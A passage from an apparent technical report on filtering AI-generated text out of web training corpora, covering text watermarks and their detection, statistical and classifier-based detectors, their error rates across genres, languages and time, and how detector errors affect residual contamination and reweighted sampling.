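SynthID-Text also has a more sensitive detector that learns how to weigh the scores. No formula gives its false positive rate, so its operator has to set the cutoff on a sample of unwatermarked text. When Dao and colleagues set the cutoff on ordinary web pages, it worked on other pages from the same collection, but on unwatermarked Python code the detector flagged more than a third of samples, averaged across watermark keys. They suspect that Google uses some version of this detector but could not confirm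 it. They also set cutoffs on web text from one year and tested them on later years, and this detector got worse faster than the others as the gap grew. This is a problem for corpus filtering because the only large samples of web text that are almost certainly human-written predate ChatGPT, so the gap between them and new text grows every year.

For methods with a formula, a stricter cutoff solves most of the problem. When Dao and colleagues lowered the nominal error rate from 1% to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000, no key flagged more than 1.5% of any collection. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, the catch rate fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% for the green-list method, and from 97.8% to 93.4% for SynthID-Text with the averaging detector. A cutoff of z = 4.2 is stricter still, but with 10,000 passages per collection, the experiment could not directly measure error rates as low as one in 90,000.

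### Many keys and many tokenizers

Each provider has its own key, so a builder who wants to remove all watermarked text has to test every page against every key. With 100 keys, a cutoff of 4.2 would produce up to 3 million false flags. To keep the expected total to one, the builder would have to raise the cutoff from about 6.2, the value for a single key, to just under 6.9. For pages with 65% green tokens, this would raise the minimum length from about 430 tokens to about 520. False positives are therefore a manageable part of the problem if the builder corrects for the number of tests.

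Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause more trouble. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared six of them. One keeps "watermark" whole, while others cut it into "water" and "mark" or into "wat", "erm" and "ark". A detector with the wrong tokenizer rebuilds the wrong lists. In the paper's tests, detection fell from 99.6% to under 2% for the green-list method and from 100% to 0.6% for SynthID-Text. Trying all six tokenizers, each at a 1% false positive rate, raised the overall rate to about 5.8% for both methods, almost exactly what six independent tests would give. Two companies that both use SynthID-Text would still need separate tests for their models.

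Wang and Li's alternative, ByteMark, attaches the signal to bytes, the numeric codes computers use to store characters, which stay the same whichever model wrote the text. A shared key and the preceding bytes assign a number between 0 and 1 to each possible next byte, and the software favours tokens whose bytes have high numbers on average. The detector repeats the calculation on the published text and checks whether the average is clearly above one half. It found 99.3 to 99.6% of watermarked texts across three datasets at a 1% error rate, and it kept working when three models took turns writing a passage. With the watermark, one 3-billion-parameter model generated text at 97.4% of its normal speed.

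All of this depends on rival companies adopting one specification and one secret key. Wang and Li acknowledge that a leak of the key would expose every participant's watermark at once. Companies may have some reason to cooperate. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content requires interoperable detection from 2 February 2027. But companies might be able to meet that requirement with a common way to query their separate detectors, without adopting a common watermark.

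### Short, predictable and edited text

A watermark is hard to embed where the model has only one likely next token. If a red token has a probability of 99%, adding 2 to the raw scores of the alternatives still leaves it at 93%, so the token provides almost no information about the key. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Code has many such places, and Nemecek and colleagues found that detection of SynthID-Text in code was near chance.

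Length matters for the same reason. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own results for textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI said the rates for mathematics were substantially lower. A scan of billions of pages would use a false positive rate far below 1% and so catch fewer short passages. Short pages may not carry a mark, since the EU code's marking provision covers only free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

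Mixing human writing into watermarked text weakens the watermark signal. Suppose a page has 200 watermarked tokens, 65% of them green, and 200 human-written tokens, half of them green. The watermarked half alone would score 4.2. The whole page has 230 green tokens out of 400 and scores only 3.0, which about one human-written page in 740 reaches by chance. A detector can look for watermarked stretches within a page, but each additional stretch it tests raises the chance of a false flag.

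Editing has a larger effect. In OpenAI's tests, the detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. *EntroBench* (2026), a watermark benchmark, also found that common changes users make without meaning to hide a text's origin weakened the signal substantially. Translation and thorough paraphrase remove most or all of the watermark. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, which Nemecek and colleagues judge consistent with published tests of the general method.

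OpenAI's 17% detection rate is a poor result for a corpus builder, because people often adapt chatbot text before publishing it. Many synthetic pages go online with hardly a word changed, however, so the figure does not mean that five in six would escape. The share published nearly unchanged is unknown, and it affects how useful watermarks are on the open web more than the choice between SynthID-Text and textGrain does. The two differ little on long, untouched text. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, without giving figures, and Dao and colleagues' reconstruction caught 99.9% of texts of about 1,000 tokens even at the strict cutoff. The weakness that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee identified appears when little of the marked text is left.

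A detected mark is also weaker evidence of authorship than it seems. If Claude translates a plumber's article, it chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries the mark even though the knowledge in it is the plumber's. If Claude only corrects the plumber's grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected. This is close to what a corpus builder worried about chatbot style needs, but one who wants to keep human knowledge on rare subjects would lose the translated article by filtering out marked text.

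### Which providers watermark text

Until 2026 Google was the main company to watermark text at scale. The Decoder reported that Google DeepMind had built SynthID into the Gemini app and website and released the text method as open source. Text from Gemini models in other companies' products may not carry the mark. Wider adoption followed the EU AI Act's marking duty, which a later section covers. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) cites SynthID as part of Google's contribution. About 190 organisations had signed the code by August, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signing is a commitment and does not show that a company already watermarks its text.

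| Provider | Method | Text covered | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website | On |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | On |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex, for eligible users in the EU | On, introduced gradually from October 2026 |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Some models sold to developers, worldwide | Off unless the customer enables it |

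Anthropic has gone furthest in watermarking text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the randomness settings. OpenAI set out a narrower plan in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026. According to Rijo, the company decided not to make watermarking a global default at launch. Most ChatGPT text written outside the EU therefore has no watermark.

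Providers cannot watermark text that people have already published. Apart from some of Gemini's output, chatbot text published from late 2022 to mid-2026 is mostly unmarked, and new crawls will keep collecting it for as long as the sites hosting it stay online.

Open-weight models leave another gap, because anyone who downloads one controls the software that draws the tokens and can leave out the watermark. Some researchers have tried placing the signal in the model's parameters instead. GaussMark, one of the methods Dao and colleagues tested, adds small random changes to part of the model, and those changes serve as the key. It caught 99.4% of marked texts at the ordinary cutoff and 89.4% at the strict one. However, its detector has to run the original model on every text, which would take far more computation across billions of pages than counting green tokens.

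### Who may check for a mark

Most corpus builders cannot use existing watermarks because they have neither the keys nor access to a detector. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output. A company filtering a training corpus does not obviously fall into any of these groups. OpenAI accepts applications for access from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case. It has not released its detector publicly on the web, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

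Even with permission, an outside builder would have to send its pages to each provider. At 1,000 pages a second, checking one crawl would take a month per provider. Sending them would also reveal to a competitor what the builder was collecting. Checking would be faster if providers shared their keys, but they have good reason not to, because a watermark is trustworthy only while its key is secret.

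Suppose half of new synthetic pages come from services that watermark, two-thirds of those reach the web largely unedited, and detectors catch 80% of these largely unedited pages. A corpus builder with access to every provider's detector would then remove about 27% of new synthetic pages. A builder with access to only one provider's detector would remove fewer.

A large provider is better placed, because it can easily scan a crawl with its own key. The scan would mainly find text from its own models, the text it has most reason to exclude from fine-tuning. It would also produce the large sample of known synthetic web pages that Visokay and colleagues lacked. The provider could use this sample to measure how often statistical detectors miss such pages, but the measured miss rates would probably be too low because the sample would over-represent long and unedited text.

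### The trace left in a trained model

Watermarked text that gets past every filter can still be detected after training, through the output of the model trained on it. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if a model trained on marked text picks up a trace of it. In green-list text, some tokens follow others more often than they would in ordinary writing. A model trained on enough of this text learns those pairings, and its own output then contains slightly more green tokens than ordinary writing would, even though its developer never used the key.

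The trace is too faint to detect in a single page. If 51% of a model's tokens are green instead of 50%, a 200-token answer has a z-score of only 0.3. But an investigator can have the model write as much as needed, and the z-score grows with the square root of the length. At about 96,000 tokens, the same 1-point excess gives a z-score of 6.2. In 2024, Sander and colleagues detected the trace with high confidence in an open-weight model when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked.

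The faults that Dao and colleagues found in individual keys matter more when testing a suspect model than when testing a single page. If a key's green lists happen to cover common word pairs, making ordinary prose 50.5% green, then 100,000 tokens from a model never trained on watermarked text would score about 3. An investigator therefore needs to compare the suspect model with similar models trained on older text, and to count repeated phrases only once. Watermarks that depend on the four preceding tokens probably leave a weaker trace than those that depend on one, because each sequence of four appears so rarely in the training text.

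A provider can use radioactivity to find out whether a competitor trained on its output, and a developer can use its own key to check whether its filters let marked text through. The test cannot identify the pages responsible, and it gives a result only after the developer has paid for the training run. A developer could first train a small model on a sample of a new corpus and test that model before the full run. The trace may be too weak to detect, though, because text with any one provider's mark probably still makes up well under 5% of a web crawl.

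## Statistical detectors: how they score text and where they fail

To find synthetic text that carries no watermark, a corpus builder has to judge pages by their wording alone. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Others learn to recognise synthetic text from labelled examples.

### Measuring predictability

A token's surprise is −ln(p), where p is the probability that a language model gives it based on the preceding tokens. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6. A text's log-perplexity is the average surprise of its tokens. Chatbots tend to generate probable words, so their text usually has a lower log-perplexity than human writing.

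Two methods from 2023 built on this. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a text and measures how its probability changes. Almost any change to a model's wording lowers the probability, because that wording is already near a local peak in probability, while a change to human wording may raise or lower it. Fast-DetectGPT saves computation by comparing each token with alternatives that a model samples at the same position. Researchers still use it as a baseline, as in *SPADE* (2026), a paper on a newer detector.

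Predictability alone misleads when the prompt was unusual. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. To a detector that cannot see the prompt, those two words look very odd together, and the answer's perplexity score of 2.20 was well above the average for human text. The team's detector, Binoculars, therefore divides a text's surprise by the surprise a model would expect at the same points:

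score = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

The denominator comes from two closely related models that read the same text. At each position, the detector calculates

−Σ p₁(v) × ln p₂(v)

over every possible next token v, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities, and then averages the results. Suppose both models give "burst" 50%, "crack" 30% and "split" 20% after "A frozen pipe can". The expected surprise is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 1.03. A writer who chooses "burst" adds 0.69 to the top of the fraction, while one who chooses "split" adds 1.61, and both add 1.03 to the bottom. Text that keeps taking the likeliest option ends up well below 1. Human text averages about 1, and Binoculars flags anything under 0.901. The capybara story scored 0.73.

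Hans and colleagues tested their detector, Binoculars, on news, fiction and student essays, and it caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It has two weaknesses as a corpus filter. First, it can flag human writing that models have memorised, because predictable text gets a low score and low scores count as machine-written. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts the team tried fell on the machine side of the cutoff. Second, it would keep some kinds of gibberish, because random strings of tokens averaged about 1.35, further above the cutoff than ordinary human writing.

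### Learning from labelled pairs

To train a classifier, developers collect human texts from before 2022 and have a language model write a counterpart to each one. Both texts in a pair cover the same subject, so the classifier has to learn differences in wording. The commercial Pangram detector learned from millions of texts in dozens of genres, and its developers repeatedly added examples close to the boundary between human and AI text.

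A yes-or-no classifier works poorly on text that a person wrote and a model edited. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) cite an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change the user's own text. Their detector, EditLens, developed at Pangram, estimates how much a model has changed a text on a scale from 0 to 1. The open detector behind the Pew estimate is a small version of EditLens and uses the same scale.

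For training, the team collected human-written reviews, stories, news articles and educational web pages. They had three commercial chatbots write a counterpart to each text and also edit the originals, with instructions ranging from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They then labeled each edited text with its distance from the original. One version of the label compares the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Another is based on how many phrases in the edited text closely match phrases in the original. The classifier learned to predict the label from the edited text alone, because people filtering a crawl don't have the original drafts.

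A score of 0.4 does not mean that a model wrote 40% of the words. In Pangram's own tests, one AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average, while editing by human experts lowered the score of AI text by 0.33. Another AI edit changed the score of AI text by only −0.05, which is good evidence that the score tracks AI involvement rather than editing in general.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the open version's scale into human text below 0.16, AI-edited text between 0.16 and 0.63, and AI-generated text above 0.63. It also reports differences in wording that a classifier could use. "Notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was about 21 times as common.

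### Error rates in independent tests

Vendors publish very low error rates. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram puts its own false positive rate on academic essays at 0.004%, or one in 25,000, and quotes a figure of 0.51% from its competitor Turnitin. Independent researchers have confirmed part of this.

Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, with the open-source detector RoBERTa. The test set contained 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and 1,992 texts from four models, according to GradPilot's marketing page *AI detector false positive rates compared*. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests study reveals* reports that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were close to zero on medium and long passages. On short passages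 they were generally below 1%, though Pangram missed 2% of restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPTZero and Originality.ai kept false positives at or below 1% on longer texts but did worse on very short ones. Jabarian said the open-source tools were "not great at all" in Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*.

Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on real web pages and misses on the RAID benchmark. The table shows their results beside those of another test of commercial detectors, which The Decoder reported in *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.

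| Detector | Human text | Wrongly flagged | Synthetic text | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0% | Answers to simple prompts | At most 0.7% |
| GPTZero | The same 495 passages | 0% | Answers to simple prompts | At most 0.7% |
| Originality.ai | The same 495 passages | 3.8% | Answers to simple prompts | At most 0.7% |
| Pangram 4 | 20,100 web pages, 2019–2021 | 0.01% | RAID | About 13% |
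| Open Pangram | 1.34 million English web pages, 2019–2021 | 4.5% | RAID | 28% |
| Binoculars | The same 1.34 million pages | 3.0% | RAID | 27% |

Zero errors on 495 passages is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would get that result about one time in 20. The 20,100 web pages are a much better test for a corpus builder. Pangram 4, a commercial model, flagged two of them, or about one in 10,000, though with only two errors the true rate could easily be three times as high.

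Miss rates are harder to estimate. The 13% for Pangram 4 is derived from the overlap between its results on RAID and those of the open model. RAID consists largely of text from 2023 models, so text from newer chatbots may be easier or harder to detect. The much lower rates in the first three rows come from plain chatbot answers. Detection fell sharply when models were given samples of an author's writing to imitate, but few people posting advice on frozen pipes will supply such samples.

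The two open detectors make different mistakes on human text. Of 1.77 million old pages containing English, both flagged only 5,278, or 0.3%, almost exactly the overlap expected by chance. A corpus builder could therefore avoid most false positives by acting only on pages that both detectors flag. But on RAID, the two agreed on only 58% of the synthetic texts.

### Unfamiliar genres and languages

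Detectors lose accuracy on kinds of text absent from their training or calibration data. Researchers often measure this with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

*Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained five classifiers on ChatGPT's answers in the HC3 dataset, then tested them on text from five other models. RoBERTa kept an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers to HC3 questions. On answers to questions from another collection, ELI5, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, whichever model wrote the text. Pangram's training data are far more varied, and Thai and colleagues report only a modest loss on workplace emails, a genre they had left out of training. EditLens fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on a measure that combines missed texts and false flags, where 1 is perfect.

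Detectors fail more often in languages other than English. On the non-English benchmark where the open Pangram model caught only 36% of synthetic texts, Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 15% and Pangram 4 caught 71%, so a better detector can avoid many of these misses. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars also missed many synthetic texts in Arabic, Russian, Bulgarian and Urdu, though it flagged few human ones. They suspect that the Falcon models it relies on are too weak in these languages to predict what a good chatbot would write.

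Classifiers can also make the more damaging error of flagging human text as machine-written. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh and found that one public detector, TMR RoBERTa, flagged 81.4% of human passages and on average gave human text higher AI scores than machine text. Likelihood methods with cutoffs set on human Kazakh text flagged only 0.6 to 1.4% of new human passages, close to the 1% target, but they missed much of the machine text. A classifier trained on Kazakh ranked texts well, but at its default cutoff it still flagged 7.6% of human test passages and 10.3% of web text. Anyone building a corpus in a smaller language therefore needs a sample of older text in that language to check a cutoff before relying on it.

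### Drift in models and in people

Even a well-tested detector becomes outdated as new models appear. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had various models rewrite the abstracts of scientific papers and ran the results through the detector Pangram. Pangram was near-perfect on older models, but shortly after GPT-5.4 was released, it flagged only 34% of that model's abstracts, even counting those it labelled AI-assisted.

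*Detecting the Machine* seems to conflict with this, since its classifiers performed well on text from models absent from their training data. But the five models in that study were open ones from 2023 and 2024, and may have written much like the ChatGPT of the same period. In Pangram's tests, EditLens lost more accuracy on text from Llama 3.3, a model excluded from its training data, than on the emails. A vendor can collect text from a new model and retrain within weeks, so the lasting risk is to corpus builders who keep using an old open detector on new crawls.

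Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues trained a word-frequency method on abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020, almost none of which a language model could have written. It estimated that models had written 15.1% of the sentences, because it counted ten years of ordinary change in vocabulary and subject matter as AI use.

People may also pick up phrases from chatbots, which would raise false positives further. This effect is much harder to measure, because a recent text full of chatbot phrasing may have been written by a chatbot. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged between 9 and 15% of recent abstracts, but the abstracts alone don't reveal how many were written with a model. To separate the two causes, researchers need new writing known to be human. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not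 Mine'*, obtained 95 such texts by recording every edit as people wrote without AI. That is too few to reveal a change of one or two percentage points in the false positive rate.

Ren and colleagues propose a detector that trains on known human texts and the large unlabelled batch it has to sort. It learns to classify all the known texts as human and as few of the unlabelled ones as possible. It can therefore detect text from a new model without labelled examples from that model, as long as the text differs from the known human texts. Because it needs a large batch, the method suits a corpus builder with an entire crawl better than a teacher with one essay. It also assumes that the human text in the batch resembles the known examples. A second version handles changes in human writing by starting from known AI text instead, but it assumes that AI text has stayed the same, and on the web both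 human and AI text are changing.

### Whether detection must eventually fail

These failures come from mismatches between training data and new text, so better data could in principle fix them. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection also has a deeper limit. Their argument uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if human and machine writing follow identical distributions, and 1 if no text could come from both.

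A detector flags some set of texts. By the definition of TV, its catch rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector with 1% false positives can catch no more than 11% of synthetic text. Applying this limit at every possible cutoff gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text is 0.9, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.995. The ceiling falls to 0.875 at a TV of 0.5 and to 0.595 at 0.1, which is hardly better than guessing. This limit applies to every detector, so if models write more like people, the best achievable detection gets worse. Sadasivan and colleagues note that a watermark can keep TV high, since it is designed to make a model's text differ from human text.

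In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion, because TV depends on how much text the detector sees. Suppose a feature of style appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of a model's, and sentences are independent. For a detector that looks only at this feature, one sentence gives a TV of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.595. With 100 sentences, the expected counts are 50 and 60, each with a standard deviation of about 5, so TV rises to about 0.68 and the ceiling to 0.95. With 400 sentences, the ceiling is 0.999. In general, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows.

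Both results are correct, and the practical disagreement is over whether the extra text is available. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute, suggests getting it from longer texts or collections of several texts. A corpus builder can pool hundreds of pages from a plumbing firm that uses one chatbot for everything, but pooling a forum mixes many writers. A short page on a site with few others leaves little to pool. Sentences on the same page also resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent sentence would. If a model matched human writing exactly, TV would stay at 0 and no amount of text would help.

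Current models are far from that point, at least in some genres. When Ren and colleagues trained and tested a detector on the same kind of abstracts, it separated human from AI text almost perfectly, often from a single sentence, so TV in that setting must be close to 1. For now, unfamiliar text limits detectors much more than the bound does.

### Which human writers detectors flag

False positives are more common for non-native English speakers. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48 and 76% of essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Learners tend to use common words and simple constructions, which makes their writing predictable.

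Later detectors seem to do better. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays that language learners had posted to a website for feedback. It correctly classed 99.67% of them as human, and correcting the essays' grammar did not change the result. However, the test did not compare learners with native speakers, and one website cannot represent all non-native writing.

On the web, false positives also depend on the kind of page. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, while Binoculars flagged 2.8%. Visokay and colleagues warn that a foreign-language menu or footer can put a page in this group, so the errors may have more to do with layout than with bilingual writers. The open Pangram model also wrongly flagged 7.9% of English pages on the most widely linked domains, which are often the sites a corpus builder most wants to keep, compared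 with 2.7% on the least linked. Binoculars erred most often on short pages, flagging 6.9% of them and 1.3% of long ones.

A poor detector can flag even skilled human writing as AI-generated. In an Authors Guild test described in The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*, some detectors cleared every human text, while others got every one wrong. Even a good detector can produce many false positives if its user counts uncertain labels as detections. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident ones, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

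### Where human text ends

A "mixed" label on an essay from 2019 is clearly a mistake, but the right label for recent text is often unclear. If a person and a model write alternate paragraphs, the drafts show who wrote each one, but if a model rewrites every sentence of a person's draft, both have shaped every sentence. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports a test on abstracts from 2013 to 2015 that a model had lightly refined. Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. A journal that permits AI editing would count those flags as errors, while a corpus builder who wants no chatbot phrasing might count the unflagged abstracts as misses.

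Dycke and colleagues measured how much the definition of synthetic text matters. They logged 362 texts by 99 people, most of whom wrote some texts with a chatbot's help, so they knew where every word came from. On average, a model supplied about half the tokens, and authorship switched 23 times in a text of about 460 words. If a text counts as synthetic when at least half its tokens came from a model, Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of the other texts and GPTZero 11.5%. But some of those other texts are nearly half AI-written, so many of the flags would be correct if the threshold were lower.

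Accuracy fell much further when the team defined violations by what the model was used for. This definition allowed sentences in which a model had only polished the language and counted other AI sentences as violations. On the same combined measure of missed texts and false flags, Pangram scored 0.93 under the half-the-tokens definition and 0.25 under the purpose-based one. The detector had no access to the prompts, and wording alone seldom shows whether a person or a model supplied the idea.

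Choosing a detector therefore also means choosing how much model-written text makes a document count as AI-generated. On the same logged texts, Visokay and colleagues found that the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of those in which a model had written less than a quarter of the tokens. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of those in which a model had written more than three-quarters. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates which words a model has edited and how heavily, so a builder could keep lightly edited pages and drop rewritten ones. But it measures only changes in wording, so a builder who wants to keep human knowledge on rare subjects faces the same problem as with watermarks.

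## Filtering a whole corpus with a fallible detector

A corpus builder applies one detector and one cutoff to billions of pages and checks almost none of the results by hand. At this scale, individual errors matter less than how much synthetic text the filter leaves in the corpus and how much human writing it removes.

### What the filter leaves behind

Let *c* be the contamination share before filtering, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate. The detector misses a fraction 1 − r of the synthetic text, so c(1 − r) of the original corpus remains as synthetic text. It wrongly removes a fraction f of the human text, so (1 − c)(1 − f) remains as human text. Residual contamination is the synthetic part of everything that remains:

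residual = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)(1 − f)]

Suppose 35% of a batch of new pages is synthetic and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages. If it catches 90% of the synthetic pages, the synthetic share of the pages left after filtering is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.6435), or about 5%. If it catches 60%, the share is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.6435), or about 18%.

| Share before filtering | 60% caught | 90% caught | 98% caught |
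|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 24% | 11.3% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 35% | 17.9% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

The filter multiplies the ratio of synthetic to human text by (1 − r) / (1 − f). A small false positive rate, f, barely affects the result. The result depends almost entirely on the catch rate, r, which is the number builders know least about.

It can also change abruptly. *DeGenTWeb* raised the catch rate by judging whole websites. The detector Binoculars caught 87% of single pages from machine-written sites. The team scored 15 pages per site, summarised the scores as nine percentiles and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier missed about 2% of machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human ones. But in September 2026 the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool, and the classifier caught none of the 67 sites the team made with the new version. It also missed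 every test site written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3.

If half the synthetic text in a crawl came from such models and the detector caught 90% of the other half, the overall catch rate would be 45%. A corpus that was 35% synthetic before filtering would be 23% synthetic afterward. Most of the remaining synthetic text would come from the newest models, and a second pass with the same detector would flag almost nothing.

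Site scoring also covers less of the corpus. Of about 1.3 million sites that the team sampled from Common Crawl, only 117,069 had 15 suitable pages. Some sites also change owners or practices. Among those with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had later pages that scored as distinctly more machine-like. Filtering such a site as a whole means either losing its older human pages or keeping the newer ones.

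### The human pages it removes

An average Common Crawl snapshot holds about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to score. If 24% are synthetic, a detector with a 1% false positive rate removes about 12 million human pages. Visokay and colleagues measured a rate of 4.5% for the open Pangram detector, which would remove about 54 million.

Corpus builders routinely accept far larger losses. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes length filters that removed 103 billion documents, or 40% of the pool. The better objection to false positives is that they fall unevenly. The open Pangram model flagged 28.5% of older pages mixing English and another language. A filter that used it would lose that share of the group, while the average loss across the corpus would still look harmless.

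Other filters already have this problem. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters that developers use against harmful content. The filters reduced harmful text, but they also left groups that are vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in the data. Filters can also remove too much text on some subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its curated web collections on science, code and mathematics. An AI-text filter's false positive rate needs to be measured separately by language, subject and type of site, because an average would hide such losses.

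### Drawing likely human pages more often

A detector's score can determine how often a model sees each document, as well as which documents to delete. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) did this in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and three versions of SmolLM2 (135 million to 1.7 billion).

As in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the models trained on their predecessors' continuations of Wikipedia passages, here 256 tokens long. Each of the ten generations started from the original pretrained model, so damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the text. When GPT-2 trained only on synthetic continuations produced by plain random sampling, its perplexity on real articles rose from 29 to 59.

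The main experiments mixed human and synthetic text without labels. To tell them apart, Drayson and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small classifier with 150 million parameters, on text from 27 language models. Its AUROC was 0.986 on familiar kinds of text and 0.943 on four unfamiliar kinds, where the synthetic texts came from GPT-4, a model absent from its training data. They then drew training documents at random, with each document's chance proportional to

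(1 − q)^b

where q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model wrote it, and b sets how strongly the draw favours human text. With b at 10, the value they used for all but the largest model, a document scored 0.2 is about 110 times as likely to come up as one scored 0.5. With b at 1, it is only 1.6 times as likely. They drew one and a half times as many documents as the pool contained and capped the number of copies of any one document.

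Models trained on the whole pool got worse over the generations, while models trained on the reweighted sample did not. When the pool was half human and half synthetic, training on the reweighted sample produced better models than training on the human half alone, which is what a perfect detector would have left. Drayson and colleagues conclude that well-chosen synthetic text has value of its own.

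Some of that advantage may come from extra training. When the pool is half human and half AI-generated text, their procedure draws three documents for every one that perfect removal would leave, and each model makes one pass over its data. The reweighted models therefore seem to have had about three times as much training as the comparison models, much of it on repeated human text. Training the comparison models on the human half three times would have been fairer.

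The result still counts against total exclusion as a goal. It fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a corpus with about 30% rewritten pages can beat one with none. If some synthetic text is useful or harmless, the builder should aim for a corpus that trains a better model, and a 5% residual may be acceptable. Reweighting also makes detector errors less final, since a human page with a slightly suspicious score keeps some chance of selection. That chance is slim at b = 10, but the best setting for the largest model was b = 1, which is much gentler.

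This result may not carry over well to a real training run. The team fine-tuned small models on polished English Wikipedia articles and did no pre-training. Compared with training on the whole pool, reweighting lowered perplexity by 4.2% for the smallest SmolLM2 model but by only 0.85% for the largest. The detector also failed at first on text from a new model family. On the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, its accuracy was 60% with one way of choosing tokens and 40% with another, which is worse than guessing. The team fixed this by retraining the detector on more data, but they noticed the problem only because they knew which texts were synthetic, which a builder with an unlabelled crawl would not know.

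### Scoring text in batches

Judging a batch of documents together averages out many of the errors on single pages. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, describe each batch with three numbers: how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly its rarer phrases tail off, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. They expect all three to shift when models wrote part of the batch. The score is the batch's distance from known human text:

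s = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the batch's three numbers, μ is their averages in human text, and Σ is a table of how much they vary, individually and together, in human text. The formula measures distance in units of ordinary variation and avoids double-counting a deviation when two of the numbers rise and fall together.

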